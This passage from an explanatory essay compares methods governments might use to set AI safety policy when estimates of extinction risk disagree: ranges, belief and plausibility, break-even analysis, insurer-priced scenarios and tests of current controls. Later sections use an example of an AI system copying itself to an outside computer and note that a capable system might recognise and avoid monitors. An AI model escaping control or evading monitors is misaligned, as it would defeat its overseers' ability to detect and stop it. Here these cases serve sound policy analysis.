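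Both rules depend heavily on whose estimates set the ends of the range. Under maxmin, the sceptics in this example have no influence, because the government would choose the halt even if their estimate were one in a trillion. Under minimax regret both ends matter, but the government would switch from the safeguards to the halt if the concerned group had said 30% instead of 25%. A single alarming estimate can therefore determine the policy, so someone has to decide whose estimates count.

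A range also takes more guesswork than a single number. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) point out in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* that an analyst who finds one probability arbitrary must now supply two, a lower and an upper. They find ranges more promising when experts agree about part of the problem. Suppose experts agreed on how dangerous AI would be at each level of ability but not on which level it will reach. They could then agree on a range for the danger, though it might be very wide.

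### How much evidence, and how much ignorance?

A range doesn't show how much evidence lies behind the estimates at either end. Lohn suggests two measures that do, belief and plausibility, which come from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a claim. You know that one face in six has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17%.
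- **Plausibility** is what remains after you take away the evidence against a claim. Only two faces are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%.
- **Probability** requires a guess about the hidden faces. If you assume they resemble the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3, or 33%.

Lohn would have experts describe AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1. They are certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the star on the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as

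p = C / (C + N)

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both have a p(doom) of 25%, because in each case C is a quarter of C + N. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and considers a catastrophe only 25% plausible. The second has almost no evidence either way, and so considers a catastrophe 99.7% plausible but has only a 0.1% belief in it. A minister who heard "25%" from both would not know how little evidence the second expert had.

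Lohn's formula assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence we have. That is a strong assumption for the second expert, who is 99.6% ignorant. If we split the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety instead, that expert's probability of catastrophe is 49.9%. The formula also gives a probability of 100% to anyone who has even slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it.

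The triplets may still help to locate a disagreement. The sceptical group's 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe (C), and disagree only about the case against it (N) and how much they don't know. Nobody asked them for triplets, so we can't tell. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn thinks these reasons suggest instead that the concerned group would have a high C and the sceptics a high N.

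To combine two experts' triplets, you multiply each part of one by each part of the other. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of safety, and another is 20% and 80% certain. Their agreement has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 on safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

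Those results assume that the experts' 85% and 80% are evidence of safety. They might be ignorance instead. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because it only means that the witness may know nothing. Lohn works through several versions of the same two estimates:

| What the 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
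|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence of safety, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Belief in catastrophe ranges from 3% to 32% even though the experts' estimates stay the same. Most of the difference comes from how the remainder is interpreted, so it is worth asking the experts what they meant by it. The choice of rule also matters, because Dempster's and Yager's rules are meant for experts with independent evidence, and people who study AI risk often read the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1.

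Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when experts disagree strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule discards the conflict between them, and because the tumour is the only diagnosis they share, it becomes 100% certain. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can lead to paradoxes, and that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify something nobody can know.

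### Should probability be part of the definition of risk?

Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, wants to replace probability with uncertainty in the definition of risk. In *On how to define, understand and describe risk* (2010), he warned that analysts who go straight to probabilities can easily overlook important uncertainties.

Flage and colleagues argue that anyone who defines risk as a combination of probability and consequences has to say what kind of probability they mean. They rule out subjective probability, because a general definition must leave room for other ways of expressing uncertainty, and frequency, because some events can't be repeated. They therefore define risk as the consequences of an activity together with our uncertainty about them, and treat probability as one of several tools for describing that uncertainty.

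A follower of Savage would reject the second step, because in Savage's theory subjective probability can express any uncertainty. Flage and colleagues also argue on practical grounds, which don't depend on the definition, that the official who has to act on a probability is usually not the analyst who stated it, and so also needs to know how good the evidence is.

They would therefore attach a judgment of the strength of the knowledge to every probability. The knowledge is weak if any of these is true:

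- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- People don't understand the process well enough to predict it.

Any estimate of AI extinction is weak by this standard, because there are no data on past cases and the experts disagree. Analysts can also change an assumption to see how much the estimate changes. In an example from Flage and colleagues, a study of a gas plant assumes that a leak would ignite at once. Analysts recalculate the expected deaths for a leak that ignites after 30 seconds. If the number rises sharply, the assumption needs more work. Someone estimating AI risk could do the same with the assumption that people would notice a dangerous system in time.

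In *Risk assessment and risk management*, Aven (2016) calls expected loss the best example of a risk concept that misleads decision-makers. Aven accepts that expected values can be informative for large populations, such as an insurer's customers.

None of this tells the official what to do. Suppose she learns that catastrophe has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, and that the knowledge behind both is weak. If she treats them as the ends of a range, the expected loss is between 8 million deaths and almost 8 billion, and she is back to choosing between maxmin and minimax regret. (Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always valid limits on a probability, so even this step may be a mistake.)

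Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead to stronger policies. But plausibility is high whenever people know little. For someone with no evidence at all, whose triplet is [0, 0, 1], an AI catastrophe is 100% plausible and so is a future without one. Aven answers that managers always have to look beyond the analysis and use their own judgment. This is honest, but it may not satisfy a government that asked for help with that judgment.

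### How well would a programme have to work?

Break-even analysis starts from what a policy costs and asks how much good it would have to do to be worth the money. If American lives are worth $3.3 quadrillion in total, at a price of $10 million each that may be too low for extinction, a $100 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least

$100 billion ÷ $3.3 quadrillion ≈ 0.00003

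or about 3 in 100,000, without any estimate of how likely extinction is.

The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for much of its assessment of major counter-terrorism rules, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). Nobody can say how likely the next attack is. The White House budget office considers judgments of that likelihood so conjectural that it leaves nearly all of the department's rules out of its yearly totals of costs and benefits, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *National security spending doesn't have to clear cost-benefit test*. Because the likelihood of an attack is so uncertain, the research organisation RAND also used break-even analysis to assess a rule on the documents travellers must show at US land borders.

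The method works best when the answer is extreme. The department's glossary, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon, gives the example of a security policy that would be worth its cost only if it made an attack a hundred times less likely. Officials thought such a reduction unlikely and rejected the policy without needing to know the exact chance of an attack.

For AI, the threshold of 3 in 100,000 looks easy to meet, but how easy it is depends on how much risk there is to remove:

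| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk that the $100 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.012% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.003% | All of it |
| One in a million | Impossible, because the whole risk is too small |

People who put the risk at 0.1% and at 25% could both support a programme that they expected to cut it by a twentieth. They would not need to agree on the level of risk, but they would need a good estimate of how much the programme would reduce it, and existing estimates differ. On Jones's baseline curve, spending $100 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 100,000, so the programme fails a cost-benefit test. If each dollar achieved as much as Shulman and Thornley assume for their broader programme, the reduction would be about 25 in 100,000 and the programme would pass easily.

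The threshold also depends on the dollar value placed on a life. Jones notes that the United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP, in lost output, to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death from COVID-19. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of 1% of GDP, or one-twelfth as much. To be worth spending at the rate Americans accepted during the pandemic, it would have to lower the risk of death by one-twelfth of that 0.3%, or 25 in 100,000. That is eight times the original threshold and leaves no margin even under Shulman and Thornley's assumption.

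### Asking insurers to price a story

All these methods take the list of dangers as given. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the larger problem with AI is that nobody has thought of many of the disasters it could cause. It proposes that one group should invent detailed disaster scenarios and another should estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do.

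Their model is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism. The government asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded on a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind had carried radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims. No such attack has happened, but an insurer that knows the location, the size of the bomb and the wind speed can look up which of its customers are in the area.

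For AI, the procedure would go like this:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of a disaster, such as a terrorist attack on the New York subway with a nerve agent that AI helped to make.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them and writes another story.

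The separation matters because a vivid story can make a disaster seem likelier than it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story are freer to say that the disaster would almost never happen.

The result is still an expected loss, since the agency multiplies each disaster's frequency by its average cost and adds up the products. If the underwriters think a disaster would happen once in a thousand years and cost $500 billion, the disaster adds $500 million a year to the total. An analyst with only a 20% chance of thinking of this disaster unaided would, on average, miss $400 million of that. Carpenter and colleagues use this reasoning to show that people who don't speculate underestimate the risk.

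However, Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimates, which could be wrong. Their model allows for mistakes about the size of losses but assumes that these average out to zero. Reading more stories would not correct a mistake that all the underwriters shared. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality unless a disaster happens.

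Estimating the frequency is especially hard. There is practically no chance of a bomb on that exact corner at that exact minute, so an underwriter has to decide which other attacks the scenario represents. The Atlanta exercise avoided this problem because it required estimates of losses but not of probability. For human extinction, we already know the loss is 8 billion lives, and all the difficulty is in estimating the frequency, on which insurers have no data. The method is therefore much better suited to disasters short of extinction.

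The stories can be useful even if nobody trusts the numbers. In the subway example, the developer could watch for requests to design a poison, and the police could then check laboratories for the ingredients. But publishing the stories could give attackers ideas. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that an AI system trying to escape human control might choose a plan nobody had written down, so they suggest keeping some stories secret.

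### Testing the nearer steps

Researchers can measure how well people control AI systems today, even though they can't measure the chance of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating how often people detect a dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it once detected, and how often they restore essential services after a specified disruption. To measure detection, researchers have to fix the tasks, the system's permissions, the length of the test and what counts as success. Detection should count only if there is still time to respond, and a monitor that raises constant false alarms shouldn't score well.

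Suppose monitors catch 90% of attempts by an AI system to copy itself to an outside computer, and staff stop 80% of the attempts they learn about. Staff then stop 72% of all attempts, and 28% succeed. If a better monitor catches 95%, 24% succeed, a seventh fewer. Break-even analysis lacks this kind of estimate, which both groups could accept whatever they think about extinction.

A more capable system might recognise the monitor and avoid it. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that recovery from a local failure doesn't show how well people would recover from a global one. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise in which researchers at RAND played terrorists planning a biological attack, and help from a language model made little difference to their plans. That was useful evidence about the models of 2024, but a government would have to repeat the exercise with each new generation of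 models.

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if a test gives a worrying result. Holden Karnofsky has proposed "if-then" commitments, under which developers would shut down a model that showed a specified dangerous ability. A sceptic who thinks the ability will never appear gives up little by agreeing, and a worried person gains a safeguard. They can disagree about p(doom) as long as they agree on the test. The commitment may be hard to enforce, because by then the company will have a very capable model that it wants to sell.

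Other policies are worth having whatever the tests show. The disease surveillance that Shulman and Thornley propose would pay for itself by preventing ordinary pandemics, and better protection of power grids against cyberattack would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. Such policies are the easiest to agree on, but they may fall far short of what is needed. The safeguards in the first table are better than nothing at either end of the range, but they leave about a billion expected deaths if the risk is 25%, so a government that adopts only policies the sceptics support is relying on the sceptics being right.

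### Can any of them set a budget?

A finance ministry wants to know how much to spend on AI safety. None of the five methods can answer this alone:

| Method | What it can tell a government | What it would still need to set a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Which policies are better at every probability in the range | Agreed limits for the range, and a rule such as minimax regret |
| Belief and plausibility | How much evidence the experts have | A way to turn evidence into a decision |
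| Break-even analysis | The smallest effect that would justify a given cost | An estimate of the programme's effect |
| Stories and underwriters | Which disasters to prepare for, and what they might cost | Reliable frequencies |
| Tests and nearer forecasts | Whether a safeguard works on present systems | A link from the test to the larger risk |

Suppose the better monitor stops a seventh of the escapes that would otherwise succeed, and that a tenth of the risk of extinction comes from such escapes. The monitor then removes one-seventieth of the total extinction risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $47 billion to the United States if the total risk is 0.1%, and about $12 trillion if it is 25%.

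The government can buy the monitor without deciding which group is right if it costs $10 billion, but not if it costs $100 billion, because the monitor is worth less than that on the sceptics' estimate and over a hundred times as much on the concerned group's. The assumption that a tenth of the risk comes from escapes is also a guess. If the true share were a hundredth, the monitor would be worth only $4.7 billion on the sceptics' estimate, and even the $10 billion purchase would depend on who is right.
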